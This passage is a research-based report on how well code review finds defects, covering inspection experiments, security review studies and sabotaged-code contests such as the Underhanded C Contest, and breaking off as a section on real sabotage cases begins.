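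The developers worked in pairs on six pieces of code, each 375 to 915 lines long. An experienced colleague had put typical defects into each piece, for a final count of 8 to 16. Every developer used both methods on different code, and the order varied between developers. The checklist had 27 questions on one page, such as whether the program gives every variable a value before using it. With the perspective method, one member of the pair acted as a code analyst, writing down what each function did and comparing it with the specification. The other acted as a tester, designing test cases and working through the code with them by hand.

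Pairs found 58% to 78% of the defects on average, depending on the method and the run. Those using perspectives did better in all three runs, although the difference in one could easily have been chance. Laitenberger and colleagues combined the runs and reported a 0.000016 probability of a difference this large if the methods were equally good, but the calculation they describe gives about 0.001, which is still strong evidence. The perspective method also took less effort per defect.

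Together, the pairs who used perspectives found every known defect in three of the pieces of code and all but one in each of the others. So the pairs shared almost no blind spots for these defects, but a colleague who plants typical defects may well leave out the kinds that nobody thinks of.

The experiment had no group that read the code in its usual way, so it does not show how much either method improves on ordinary practice. The developers had also just been trained and had no time limit. A team can still use the main idea with little effort by asking one reviewer to write down what the code does and another to work out what would break it. For the clinic's deletion program, the second reviewer would soon try a patient with two visits eight years apart and find out which visit the program counts from.

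### How much code, and how fast

Much of the common advice about review size comes from a study at Cisco. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool Cisco used, ran the study and summarized it in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it went into the shared code. The tool recorded 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines.

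Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review went above 200 lines, so Smart Bear recommended 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the maximum. Reviewers who went faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour also found fewer. Smart Bear concluded that reviewers going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably weren't looking at the code at all. These rates are several times faster than Fagan's for systems software, but close to the ones he reported for business programs.

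The average review at Cisco covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum. A few very large changes could account for much of that average.

Smart Bear was selling a product for quick, lightweight review, so it had an interest in finding that such review works. Its study design is also weak because nobody assigned changes to be large or small. Large changes may contain a lot of copied or machine-written code with few defects, and reviewers may read fast because the code is simple. Some of the drop in defects found could therefore reflect better code instead of worse reviewing. Still, the drop is consistent with the study by Gonçalves and colleagues, in which reviewers stopped reading from top to bottom when changes grew large.

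Smart Bear also recommended stopping a review after 60 to 90 minutes. It reached the one-hour figure partly by dividing its maximum review size by its maximum review speed, so the data on size and speed are not independent evidence for it. Fagan based his two-hour limit on watching teams tire.

In about 15% of the reviews at Cisco, the author added notes for the reviewers before the review began, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Smart Bear thought that authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes might have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. After reading 300 of these reviews, it chose the first explanation because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at code elsewhere. That is reasonable evidence that reviewers were thinking for themselves, but it does not show that the authors had already removed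 the defects. A simple precaution is to have one reviewer read the code before seeing the author's notes.

### What reviewers mostly find

Most review findings concern how easy the code is to maintain, rather than mistakes in what the program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, observed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and collected the results of 23 student reviews. About 75% of the findings were *evolvability defects*, which make the code harder to understand or change, as opposed to *functional defects*, which can make the program fail when it runs.

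Studies that counted findings in different ways got similar results:

| Reviews | What the researchers counted | Share that concerned how the program behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 88 inspections (Porter and colleagues) | issues recorded in meetings | 18% |
| Nine company reviews (Mäntylä and Lassenius) | findings | about 20% |
| 23 student reviews (Mäntylä and Lassenius) | findings | 13% |
| Over 3,000 inspections, reported by O'Neill | defects | 15% |
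| Microsoft, 2015 | reviewers' comments | about 15%, including possible defects |

Mäntylä and Lassenius warn that O'Neill describes his methods only vaguely. The Microsoft researchers counted comments that might indicate a defect, so the share that identified a real one could be lower. The row for Lucent also omits the issues that individual reviewers noted before the meeting, only 13% of which turned out to be real defects.

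These percentages show how reviewers spend their attention, though they are not detection rates. They also make it risky to compare defect counts from different organisations. Lucent's reviewers found a median of 12 real defects per thousand lines, while Smart Bear told readers to expect at least 50 in new code. If 18% of the issues Lucent's reviewers raised were real defects, they raised very roughly 65 issues of all kinds per thousand lines, so much of the gap may come from what each study called a defect.

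The other findings can also be useful. About half of the evolvability defects in the company reviews concerned the structure of the code, such as a function in the wrong place. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which programmers took 28% longer to add a feature, and 36% longer to fix errors, in the worse-structured of two versions of the same system. These delays add up in a program that people will change for eight years, but functional defects matter more to someone deciding whether to release it tonight. Computer tools can handle much of the formatting, which leaves reviewers more time to look for functional defects.

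### How a failing review looks

Suppose a programmer submits 1,800 changed lines of the clinic's software, and a colleague approves them twelve minutes later with two comments, both about variable names. That is a rate of 9,000 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, reading the change would have taken four and a half hours, spread over several sessions.

Review tools usually record the size of each change and the time of approval, so a manager can look for large changes that were approved quickly. Size matters because three minutes is enough to review a 20-line change. The time between submission and approval also includes waiting, so a change approved after two days may have been read for only two minutes. A very short gap is therefore good evidence that a large change got a shallow review, but a long gap doesn't show that the reviewer was careful.

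Comments that only concern style are a weaker sign. If 15% of comments usually point to a possible defect, and comments are independent, a set of five will include no such comment about 44% of the time, and a set of twenty about 4% of the time. Real comments cluster, so long runs without a comment about a defect are more common than this. The manager should look at a month of reviews by the same people instead of judging a single one.

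Even a month in which reviewers find no defects is ambiguous. At Lucent, reviewers found fewer real defects after the first three months, though they raised as many issues as before. The researchers could not tell whether programmers were making fewer mistakes or reviewers were missing more. To find out, a team can plant a few defects and see whether reviewers catch them, or check whether users still find as many defects as they used to.

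If a change is too large, the author can split it into parts that each make sense alone. Telling reviewers to try harder won't help much. If the change can't be split, the reviewers can agree which parts to read closely and record which parts nobody read, so that whoever decides on the release knows.

### What detection rate to expect

Laitenberger and colleagues cite claims that inspections catch between 50% and 90% of defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a summary figure of 60%, close to the 57% average that El-Emam and Laitenberger reported. The Bosch pairs' averages of 58% to 78% are similar, and Fagan's 82% is higher partly because it combines two inspections.

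Two trained people who carefully read a few hundred lines against a good specification will probably find 50% to 75% of the defects, and 60% is a reasonable starting estimate. One person will usually find fewer. If the Bosch developers missed defects independently of their partners, each found roughly 35% to 55% alone. The studies of modern code review described here counted only what reviewers found, so they give no detection rate. When a reviewer approves thousands of lines in minutes, it is safer to assume that the review found almost nothing.

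Single reviews will often fall outside the range. At Bosch, results for individual pairs typically differed from the average by 14 to 21 percentage points, so about one pair in six could be expected to fall below the average by more than that. A pair with an average detection rate of 60% would leave 8 defects in a program with 20, and an unlucky pair could easily leave 12. Planted defects may also be easier to find than real ones. An organisation without its own measurements should therefore check whether it could still accept the release if its reviewers had found only 40% of the defects.

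## Reviewing code for security flaws

A 60% detection rate is a suitable starting estimate for ordinary mistakes but too optimistic for many vulnerabilities. When researchers planted security flaws in short programs and asked developers for a normal review, between 3% and 65% of the developers noticed a given flaw. Detection depended heavily on whether the developers already knew that kind of flaw and whether anybody had asked them to think about security.

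### Why reviewers read past vulnerabilities

Ordinary mistakes tend to show up in normal use. A vulnerability, like the one in the clinic's unguarded form, may not.

Suppose the clinic adds a box where staff enter how many extra years to keep a patient's records. The programmer tries 1, 2 and 5, and the program adds those years to the usual seven. If someone enters −7, the retention period becomes zero and the program deletes the file that night. The sum is correct, but the code lacks a line that rejects negative numbers, and a missing line is harder to notice than a wrong one. Gonçalves and colleagues observed that reviewers often compared the code with the change they expected, which won't help here because this code matches what a reviewer would expect.

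A security flaw can also be serious even if normal use rarely triggers it. Honest staff may never type a negative number, so a reviewer could reasonably ignore a failure to handle one if it were only an ordinary defect. But an attacker searches for a harmful input and can then use it repeatedly.

Many reviewers do not look for vulnerabilities. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 people, most of them developers. When asked what they look for in a review, 9 mentioned security, but when asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it. Some may have taken security for granted and not mentioned it, but the experiments below suggest that the unprompted answers are closer to what reviewers do.

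Respondents most often blamed a lack of training and knowledge, and two thirds said their employers offered no security training. Some pointed to problems that training would not fix. A few vulnerabilities appear only when the code runs, and others come from interactions between distant parts of a program, which are hard to see from a single change. The program may also rely on third-party libraries whose code the reviewer never sees.

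### A famous flaw and an obscure one

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, measured how much it helps reviewers to already know about a flaw. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, and asked each to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations. They told participants that they wanted to improve code review, without mentioning security.

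The researchers planted one of two vulnerabilities in the code and assigned the versions at random. In one version, the program inserted an employee number directly into a database command, which allows SQL injection, an attack described in MITRE's glossary. In the other, it accepted an amount without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from failing to check outside input, and reviewers could find either one by reading the code they were given.

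Of the 80 participants who reviewed code with the database flaw, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who reviewed code with the quantity flaw. Braz and colleagues say that developers were seven times more likely to find the database flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds (52 to 28 against 14 to 52). The probability was about three times as high. Participants who caught the database flaw often said that it was common and easy to spot. Textbooks teach that attack and a well-known web comic is about it, but a reviewer who sees an unchecked quantity has to work out the attack for themselves.

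The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 of 28 found the database flaw, but only 7 of 52 found the quantity flaw. In the end 60 people never found theirs, and 45 of them had the quantity flaw. (In places the paper's text gives 18% for first-time detection of the quantity flaw and 91% for its share of the final misses. The counts in its tables give 21% and 75%.)

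The participants knew that the roughly 145 lines they were reviewing contained a vulnerability, a hint that reviewers at work never get. Even so, two thirds of those whose code had the quantity flaw failed to find it. When the researchers showed them the answer, they mostly blamed inattention or a focus on other aspects of the code. Eight had mistaken a different bug for the vulnerability.

Braz and colleagues also put an ordinary programming mistake into both versions to check that participants were making an effort, and 76 of the 146 found it. Those who did were not detectably better at finding the vulnerability, so a colleague's good record with ordinary bugs may not be a reliable guide when choosing a security reviewer. Years of professional experience made no detectable difference either. People who often reviewed code, and those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own,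 did better.

Braz and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that found security review to be fairly ineffective. In that study, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These included database injection and two other common types:

- In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in other people's browsers.
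- In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may come from a skilled reviewer or from one who reports every suspicion.

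### What happens when someone asks

A warning after the review helped some people, which suggests that they had the knowledge but weren't using it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a request made before the review would work better. They had 150 people review 160 lines of Java that register new users of a web service, with two vulnerabilities planted in them. If a certain database command failed, the program copied it into a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The program also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that is no longer safe. MD5 is so fast that an attacker who steals the scrambled passwords can try enormous numbers of guesses.

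The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. They then gave four randomly chosen groups different instructions:

| What the reviewers received | Found the passwords in the log | Found the outdated MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| A request to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The request and a 22-question checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
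| The request and a 7-question checklist tailored to the code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Reviewers who received only a request to look for security flaws found 54% of the flaws they could have found, against 12% for those who were told nothing about security, so a sentence or two of instruction raised the detection rate more than fourfold. The paper's headline claim that instructed reviewers were "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability is again a ratio of odds. The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts, because it prints 61% for 28 of 41, which is 68%.

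Nobody in the group without instructions found both flaws. Of the 117 people in the other groups, 43 found both, but 33 found neither, even though they knew what the researchers were interested in.

The checklists made no significant difference, although both contained questions that pointed towards the planted flaws. But 32 of the 76 people who had a checklist called it helpful. One had overlooked the data going into the log until a question on the list prompted them to check it. The question about the choice of method didn't help others, who either already knew that MD5 was unsafe or had never heard that it was and thought it a good choice. A few read the checklist only after they had finished, or ignored it.

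The experiment was too small to show that checklists are useless. With about 40 people per group, it could easily have missed a real improvement of 10 percentage points, and might have missed one of 20. The result suggests that an organisation should ask for a security review in plain words before it spends time perfecting a checklist.

Both experiments used volunteers, and many dropped out. In 2022, 522 people opened the study's website and 150 completed valid reviews. The participants had no stake in the code and no colleagues to consult, so they may have been less careful than at work. But the changes were short and contained everything a reviewer needed to recognise the flaws, which is often untrue of real changes. The detection rates might therefore be higher or lower elsewhere. The differences between the groups are better evidence than the rates themselves because the researchers assigned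 people at random.

### Writing the brief

Whoever commissions a review should tell the reviewers to look for security problems. Otherwise, a clean result is only weak evidence that the code is secure. Suppose that one program in five of a certain kind protects its passwords with an outdated method. If a reviewer who was told nothing about security finds no problem, the formula for clean reviews puts the chance of the flaw at 16%, down from 20%. If the reviewer had been told to look for security problems, the chance would fall to about 9%. For a flaw as hard to notice as the passwords in the log, a clean review without instructions would barely change the estimate.

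Security review is probably better as a separate task than as part of an ordinary review. In the 2021 experiment, 70 people missed the ordinary bug in their first review, and none of those who went back to look for a vulnerability reported the bug the second time. They had no particular reason to report it, so this is weak evidence that looking for vulnerabilities distracts people from other defects. But it takes little effort to assign the two jobs to different people, or to one person on different days.

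Adding reviewers also helps when each one is this likely to miss a flaw. If an organisation chose two people at random from a pool like the 2022 participants and asked both to look for security problems, at least one would notice the outdated MD5 about 86% of the time and the passwords in the log about 71% of the time. At least one would notice the quantity flaw about 54% of the time, even if both were explicitly warned that a vulnerability was present. Two colleagues who took the same security course would do worse than two people chosen at random.

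Instructions mainly help people use knowledge they already have. The word "vulnerability" made many participants think of database injection, but few thought of negative numbers. More of them would probably have found the quantity flaw if they had been asked what happens when a number is negative, zero or very large, but neither experiment tested this. People can only write such specific questions for flaws that someone has foreseen.

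One partial remedy is to organise the search by input instead of by type of flaw. The reviewer lists every value that comes from outside the program and works out the most harmful thing somebody could send for each. This resembles the tester's role in the perspective-based reading at Bosch, and it can reveal flaws that are on nobody's list. It depends on the reviewer's imagination, though, and misses problems that don't start with an input, such as an outdated way of scrambling passwords. Whatever the method, the organisation should keep the brief with the result so that whoever decides on the release knows what the reviewers looked for.

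### What reviewers raise in real projects

Reviewers in large projects notice a wide range of security problems. In *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) searched 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, which provides encryption for many other programs, and PHP, a programming language for web applications. Both are open-source projects that require code review. The researchers ranked the comments by similarity to MITRE's descriptions of coding weaknesses, read the 6,146 closest matches and kept 330 that raised a security concern.

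These comments covered 35 of the 40 categories in the version of MITRE's list the researchers used. For example, an OpenSSL reviewer noticed that the program no longer had a record of where a security certificate came from, so it could not distinguish a trusted certificate from one an attacker had supplied. Reviewers usually pointed out such faults without naming an attack. In a random sample of 800 comments, 151 mentioned a coding weakness and 6 explicitly mentioned a vulnerability.

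The reviewers' concerns did not match the vulnerabilities that people later found. Errors in handling memory, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data, accounted for 21% of OpenSSL's known vulnerabilities and 29% of PHP's, but only 4% and 3% of the concerns that reviewers raised. Reviewers raised authentication problems, where a program fails to check properly who it is dealing with, much more often than those problems appeared among the known vulnerabilities.

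Reviewers may be overlooking memory errors, which often depend on how several distant pieces of code behave together, or memory errors may be overrepresented among known vulnerabilities because automated tools are good at finding them. The 330 comments the researchers kept may also be unrepresentative. If 19% of all comments mention a weakness, as in the random sample, the full collection would contain about 25,000 such comments. A reviewer who wrote "this needs one more byte" might have been pointing out a memory error in words very unlike MITRE's description. Because the counts may leave out many relevant comments, they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

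Charoenwet and colleagues also followed what happened after a reviewer raised a concern, and could trace the outcome in 309 cases:

| What happened | Concerns |
|---|---|
| The author fixed the problem in the same change | 115 (37%) |
| The author tried to fix it, but the reviewers never accepted the result | 11 (4%) |
| They agreed to fix it in a separate change | 42 (14%) |
| They could not agree on a solution | 58 (19%) |
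| They decided it was a false alarm or an acceptable design choice | 67 (22%) |
| Nobody responded | 16 (5%) |

In 23 of the cases without an agreed solution, the project merged the code anyway, with no sign that anyone had dealt with the concern. The researchers also could not confirm that all the promised separate fixes were made. Detection rates measured in experiments don't show whether flaws get fixed, because they count a flaw as found once somebody mentions it. Before a release, someone should check that each security concern in the review record has a fix or a written reason for leaving it.

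Researchers disagree about how much code review improves security. Braz and colleagues (2021) cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects, which concluded that review reduces security bugs. They also cite studies which found that software with more reviews and more reviewers tended to be more secure, and a study of Google's Chromium browser project that contradicts those findings. Projects that review a lot differ in many other ways from those that don't, and teams may assign more reviewers to code that is already risky, so these comparisons cannot establish how much review itself improves security.

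### Reading code and using other methods

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner looked for vulnerabilities in nine versions of the same web application, both by reading the source code and by using an automated tool that attacks a running application from outside. Reading found 71 vulnerabilities and the tool found 39. Only 19 were found by both methods, so reading missed 20 of the 91 vulnerabilities found in total.

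Reading did better, but it missed at least 20 of the 91 vulnerabilities. The formula for comparing two reviewers' lists gives an estimated total of 71 × 39 ÷ 19, or about 146. If that is right, 55 vulnerabilities remained undetected and reading had found about half of the total. The estimate is probably too high, because the two methods are good at finding different kinds of vulnerabilities.

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, compared four other techniques on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. None of them involved people reading the code from beginning to end. At 400 lines an hour, that would take one person about 10,000 hours, or roughly five working years. Instead, the researchers used these techniques:

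| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | Of which more severe | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners that search the source code for suspicious patterns | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| People attacking the running system however they liked | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| People following prepared tests on the running system | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Tools attacking the running system automatically | 23 | 17 | 13 |

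The four techniques found 1,033 different vulnerabilities. Of these, 97% were each found by only one technique, and just one was found by all four. An organisation that relied on any single technique would have missed most of what the others found. One scanner found 598 vulnerabilities and the other found 235, but they had only 10 in common. Because the scanners search for different patterns, the overlap formula is unreliable here and gives a total of about 14,000.

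The scanners found by far the most flaws, but most of them were minor. People attacking the system freely found more of the severe vulnerabilities than any other technique did, including 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws. The totals are not a fair comparison, though, because 62 students took part in that search. Elder and colleagues also measured speed, using student teams on part of the system. People searching freely found an average of 2.2 vulnerabilities an hour, compared with 1.2 for those using scanners, 0.7 for those following prepared tests and 0.6 for those using automated attacks.

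The prepared tests were slow, but they were the only technique that found at least one severe vulnerability in every category the study covered. So a prepared list can make a search broader even if it doesn't make it faster. A team with time for both could let its testers search freely first, then work through a standard set of tests to reach areas nobody thought to try.

These results come from one system, OpenMRS, and largely from students. The mix of vulnerabilities would differ elsewhere, because OpenMRS is mostly written in Java, which prevents many of the memory errors common among vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and PHP.

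### What later discoveries show about earlier reviews

Vulnerabilities that reviewers missed continue to surface in long-established projects. Charoenwet and colleagues counted 101 entries for OpenSSL in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities between 2013 and 2022, and 277 for PHP between 2011 and 2022. Some of these flaws may be in code that nobody reviewed under the current rules.

Heartbleed, a famous vulnerability in OpenSSL, existed because the code did not check a message's stated length against its real length. An attacker could send a short message, claim it was longer, and receive a reply filled out to the claimed length with whatever came next in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords. A colleague of the code's author reviewed it before OpenSSL released it in 2012, and the public learned of the flaw in 2014.

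A new search of old code can serve as a test of its earlier reviews, whether people, scanners or AI models do the searching. Only confirmed flaws should count. Their ages also matter, because a flaw that has been there for ten years got past the original reviewer and probably many people who have worked on nearby lines since.

Before the clinic builds its program on someone else's library, it can look up the library's recently discovered vulnerabilities and how long each had been in the code. If several had been there for many years, the clinic shouldn't take much comfort from the number of people who have read that code.

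## Reviewing code whose author may have hidden something

Heartbleed was an accident, as far as anyone knows, and Braz and colleagues modelled their planted flaws on mistakes that programmers commonly make. A saboteur can choose the flaw, and will look for one that reviewers tend to miss, preferably one that will pass for a mistake if a reviewer does notice it. Detection rates measured on honest mistakes therefore overstate how often reviewers would catch sabotage, and the few experiments on sabotage are too small to give a reliable rate for it.

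### What a saboteur can choose

In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers noticed the unchecked database command 65% of the time and the unchecked quantity 21% of the time. If honest programmers made these two mistakes equally often, a reviewer would find about 43% of them. A saboteur who had read the study would plant only the unchecked quantity, lowering the detection rate to 21%. Three independent reviewers would all miss it about half the time. The detection rate for honest mistakes is an average over all the kinds people make, but for sabotage it is closer to the rate for the hardest-to-notice flaw that serves the saboteur's purpose.

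The methods for estimating what a review missed also work badly here. Seeding covers only the kinds of flaw somebody has thought of. A manager learns very little from comparing two reviewers' lists when only one flaw matters. Waiting for defects to surface in use fails if the flaw does nothing until its author triggers it.

Sabotage is also rare, which makes it harder to recognise. Suppose one change in a thousand is malicious, and reviewers become suspicious of half the malicious changes and 1% of the honest ones. They will then question about 20 honest changes for every malicious one. These numbers are invented, but in most organisations the true share of malicious changes is probably even lower. A reviewer who asks about an odd line is nearly always talking to an honest colleague, so when the author apologises and fixes it, nobody thinks about it again, and a saboteur can try something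 else later.

Wheeler (2020) points out in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, that saboteurs must write code that does a specific wrong thing while appearing to do the right thing. Because the code has to do that wrong thing, a reviewer can work backwards from the harm. Anyone who wants to steal patient records through the clinic's deletion program has to get the records out of it somehow, so the reviewer can list every place where the program sends or stores data and demand a reason for each one. This is much less work than suspecting every line equally, but it only covers the kinds of harm the reviewer has thought of.

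### The Underhanded C Contest

Programmers have competed to write code like this. In 2004, Daniel Horn ran the Obfuscated V Contest, which asked for simple programs that miscount votes while seeming to count them correctly. He wanted to raise questions about the security of electronic voting machines, according to Binghamton University. Scott Craver, who teaches computer engineering there, was impressed that even a short program for counting characters could be made to fail on one particular day, so that testing on any other day would miss the fault. He started the Underhanded C Contest, which he ran from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. C is a widely used programming language that gives the programmer close control of the computer's memory and does little to prevent its misuse.

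Each year Craver set a small data-processing task and asked for readable, innocent-looking code that did something malicious. The code had to miscount votes one year, skim money from financial transactions in another, and in 2014 let a social network's users find out they were under surveillance.

The last round, in 2015, used a problem from arms control. Craver ran it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Two imaginary countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each warhead contains real nuclear material. A scan would show this but would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the countries agree on a computer program that compares the scan with a reference scan and tells the inspectors only "yes" or "no".

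Entrants wrote the code that compares a scan with a reference scan, which they could assume was genuine. The Underhanded C Contest's *This Year* (2015) required this code to work properly in general, returning "no" whenever the two scans clearly differed, but to return "yes" for a fake under special conditions that the inspected country could arrange.

The scoring reflects what Craver thought makes sabotage dangerous. Short, readable programs earned more points because it is harder to hide something in them. Flaws also earned more points if they would rarely occur by accident, still looked innocent in an editor that colour-codes syntax, or were ones their author could plausibly call a mistake. Tricks that relied on misreading counted as much as technical ones. Entrants explained their flaws in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without knowing the flaw.

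Craver (2016) reported in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* that the contest drew more than 40 entries. Linus Åkesson of Lund, Sweden, won the $1,000 prize. Craver described Åkesson's program as short, readable and completely innocent-looking, with a fault that an adversary could trigger under realistic conditions. If a country used a similar program, inspectors could certify the destruction of warheads that never existed.

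### What the contest proves

The contest shows that a skilled programmer can write sabotaged code that passes an informal inspection, even when the code is short. It does not measure how often reviewers would catch such code, because the judges knew that every entry was malicious, or how often they would wrongly suspect honest code, because there was none. To measure either rate, the organisers would have had to mix in honest solutions to the same task and give reviewers a fixed time to sort them.

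Entrants had three months to write sabotage that looked innocent. Craver told The Christian Science Monitor that, as a rough guess, fewer than half the entries would fool him if he inspected them in the real world. Many were suspiciously long or convoluted for a task that should need no more than about 100 lines. His guess is one expert's opinion of his own ability, but it suggests that hiding sabotage is harder than the winning entries make it look.

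Craver (2015), in *2014 Winners*, admits that he stared for some time at one of the best entries, an extremely short and readable program, without finding the flaw he knew was there. The flaw was not in the code he was looking at. Even careful reviewers can miss a flaw in something the code depends on if they read only the code itself.

The Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ* rejects the suggestion that the contest discredits open-source software, arguing that it shows the need for more code review. It also mentions a historical precedent for the arms-control task. In the late 1970s, Gustavus Simmons found a potential vulnerability in a system that the United States and the Soviet Union had developed together to carry out part of a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, which announced the 2015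 winner, noted that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms-control verification software. Inspectors could gain confidence in hardware by picking units at random, buying them without revealing the purpose, or taking them apart, but there was no agreed equivalent for programs.

### Simple tools against hidden flaws

Wheeler asked whether ordinary programming tools could catch what human readers miss. He used the entries from Horn's 2004 voting contest, the earliest public collection of deliberately sabotaged code he had found. He left out one entry whose published version contained no sabotage, leaving 40 programs. The flaws in 25 of them belonged to five types, several of which are mistakes programmers often make by accident.

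He then chose five countermeasures:

- running the program with a tool that reports any use of memory it should not touch, which roughly halves its speed
- sharply restricting macros, a feature of C that rewrites parts of the code before the computer translates it
- forbidding names that people could easily confuse with numbers or with each other
- making developers use editors that colour the code, and reformatting it automatically so that its author does not control the layout
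- switching on a large set of warnings in the *compiler*, the tool that translates the code into a program the computer can run.

| Result for the 40 programs | Programs |
|---|---|
| At least one countermeasure caught the flaw | 30 |
| A compiler warning should have caught it but failed because of a bug in the compiler | 1 |
| No countermeasure caught it, but Wheeler thought reviewers would find the code suspicious | 6 |
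| No countermeasure caught it, and the code did not look suspicious | 3 |

That is a good result for such simple measures, but it is weak evidence of how well they would work against a new saboteur, because Wheeler chose them after studying the entries. He acknowledges this and says he only wanted to show that simple measures can often work. He ran the compiler on every program, but he did not try some of the other measures and instead reasoned about what they would have caught. He labelled six programs "suspicious" on his own judgement, and nobody gave them to reviewers. Two of the 40 programs were his own contest entries.

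The larger difficulty is that a saboteur can test a flaw against the same tools. Someone who knows which compiler warnings a company switches on can keep changing the flaw until none appears. The entrants of 2004 had no reason to avoid these particular countermeasures, but entrants to the later contest already had to adapt in this way, because Craver gave extra points for flaws that survived syntax colouring. Wheeler proposes publishing some countermeasures and keeping the details of others private, so that a saboteur can't test against all of them. He argues that countermeasures don't have to be perfect if they make exposure likely enough to put people off.

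False alarms also matter. Wheeler counted a warning only if it pointed to the sabotage, but many of the programs also contained an unrelated common mistake. A team that gets hundreds of warnings about code nobody sabotaged will stop reading them. It makes sense to clear the existing warnings first, then require the author to explain each new one.

Tools helped least with flaws that take specialist knowledge to recognize. Many winners of a similar contest for encryption software used weaknesses in the mathematics or the design, and code with these weaknesses looks ordinary to a general programmer. Wheeler concludes that specialists must review such code in depth.

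He also noticed that the flaws became easier to find as he worked through the entries. He had sorted them from hardest to easiest, which could explain it, but he suspected that reading sabotaged code also trains the reader. Nobody has tested this properly, but a review team could try it by spending an afternoon on old contest entries.

### Reviewers who knew about the sabotage

Two exercises at universities went further than the contests, by giving sabotaged voting software to people whose task was to find the sabotage.

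The first involved Pvote, a voting machine program by Ka-Ping Yee, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Yee made it as secure and as easy to check as he could, using only 460 lines of Python, a language that most programmers find easy to read. When experts reviewed it in 2007, he and David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also gave them a sabotaged version. Wagner later described the set-up and challenged the public to try it, in a message that Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces.

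The reviewers had many advantages. They knew that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one deliberate bug. They had an explanation of the program's design and a long document arguing, step by step, why the original code was secure. They could also question the authors.

Yee and Wagner chose a bug that the usual pre-election test would not reveal. In that test, officials cast some ballots, typically with at least one vote for every candidate, and check that the machine counts them correctly.

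Wagner wrote his message as a puzzle for readers and did not include the reviewers' results. The exercise is still a useful model for questioning an author who may be dishonest. Yee warned the reviewers to treat him and Wagner as adversaries who might lie. To save time, the two promised to answer truthfully any question whose answer the reviewers could in principle check themselves, such as how Python works or what the program does when it runs. The reviewers could not rely on their answers to other questions.

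A review leader can treat claims that reviewers can check differently from claims they can't, without accusing anyone. If the clinic's programmer says a certain function runs only once a night, the reviewer can check that by running the program. If the programmer says a strange piece of code is there for historical reasons, the reviewer can't check it and should ask for the code to be removed or rewritten, which takes an honest programmer only a little time.

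The second exercise used Hack-a-Vote, a simplified voting machine that Dan Wallach of Rice University built for his computer security course. In 2003, pairs of students played corrupt programmers and spent two weeks adding hidden flaws to it. Some flaws changed the result, while others let people vote twice, revealed how individuals had voted, or disabled the machine. Each pair then had a week to find the flaws in versions sabotaged by two other pairs. They could use their memory of the original program, but the university's honour code prohibited comparing the files directly.

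Two pairs of reviewers examined each program. Only one flaw was missed by both pairs, and about two thirds were found by both. An average pair must therefore have found roughly 80% of the flaws, which is better than the 60% that is a reasonable starting estimate for honest mistakes. Some pairs noticed a flaw without working out what it would do.

The students had advantages that real reviewers don't. They knew the original program well, and it had about 2,000 lines of clean, well-commented code. The rules did not allow large changes, and everybody knew that somebody had sabotaged the program. The saboteurs were also students, who had two weeks to do the work as part of a course. A professional with more time would probably have hidden the sabotage better, though a professional reviewer might have been better at finding it.

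In *Hack-a-vote* (2008), a university press statement about a later class, Wallach reported that students "often, but not always" find the changes. He added that real voting machines run much larger and more complex software, and that there was little reason to think official certification would catch what his students caught. An employee of a company that had reviewed one manufacturer's voting software, which had over 50,000 lines, guessed that the chance of hidden malicious code going unnoticed was 99.9%.

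### What happened in real attempts

Few cases of deliberate sabotage are public, and any that succeeded completely are still unknown. In the known cases, reading the code rarely raised the first suspicion.

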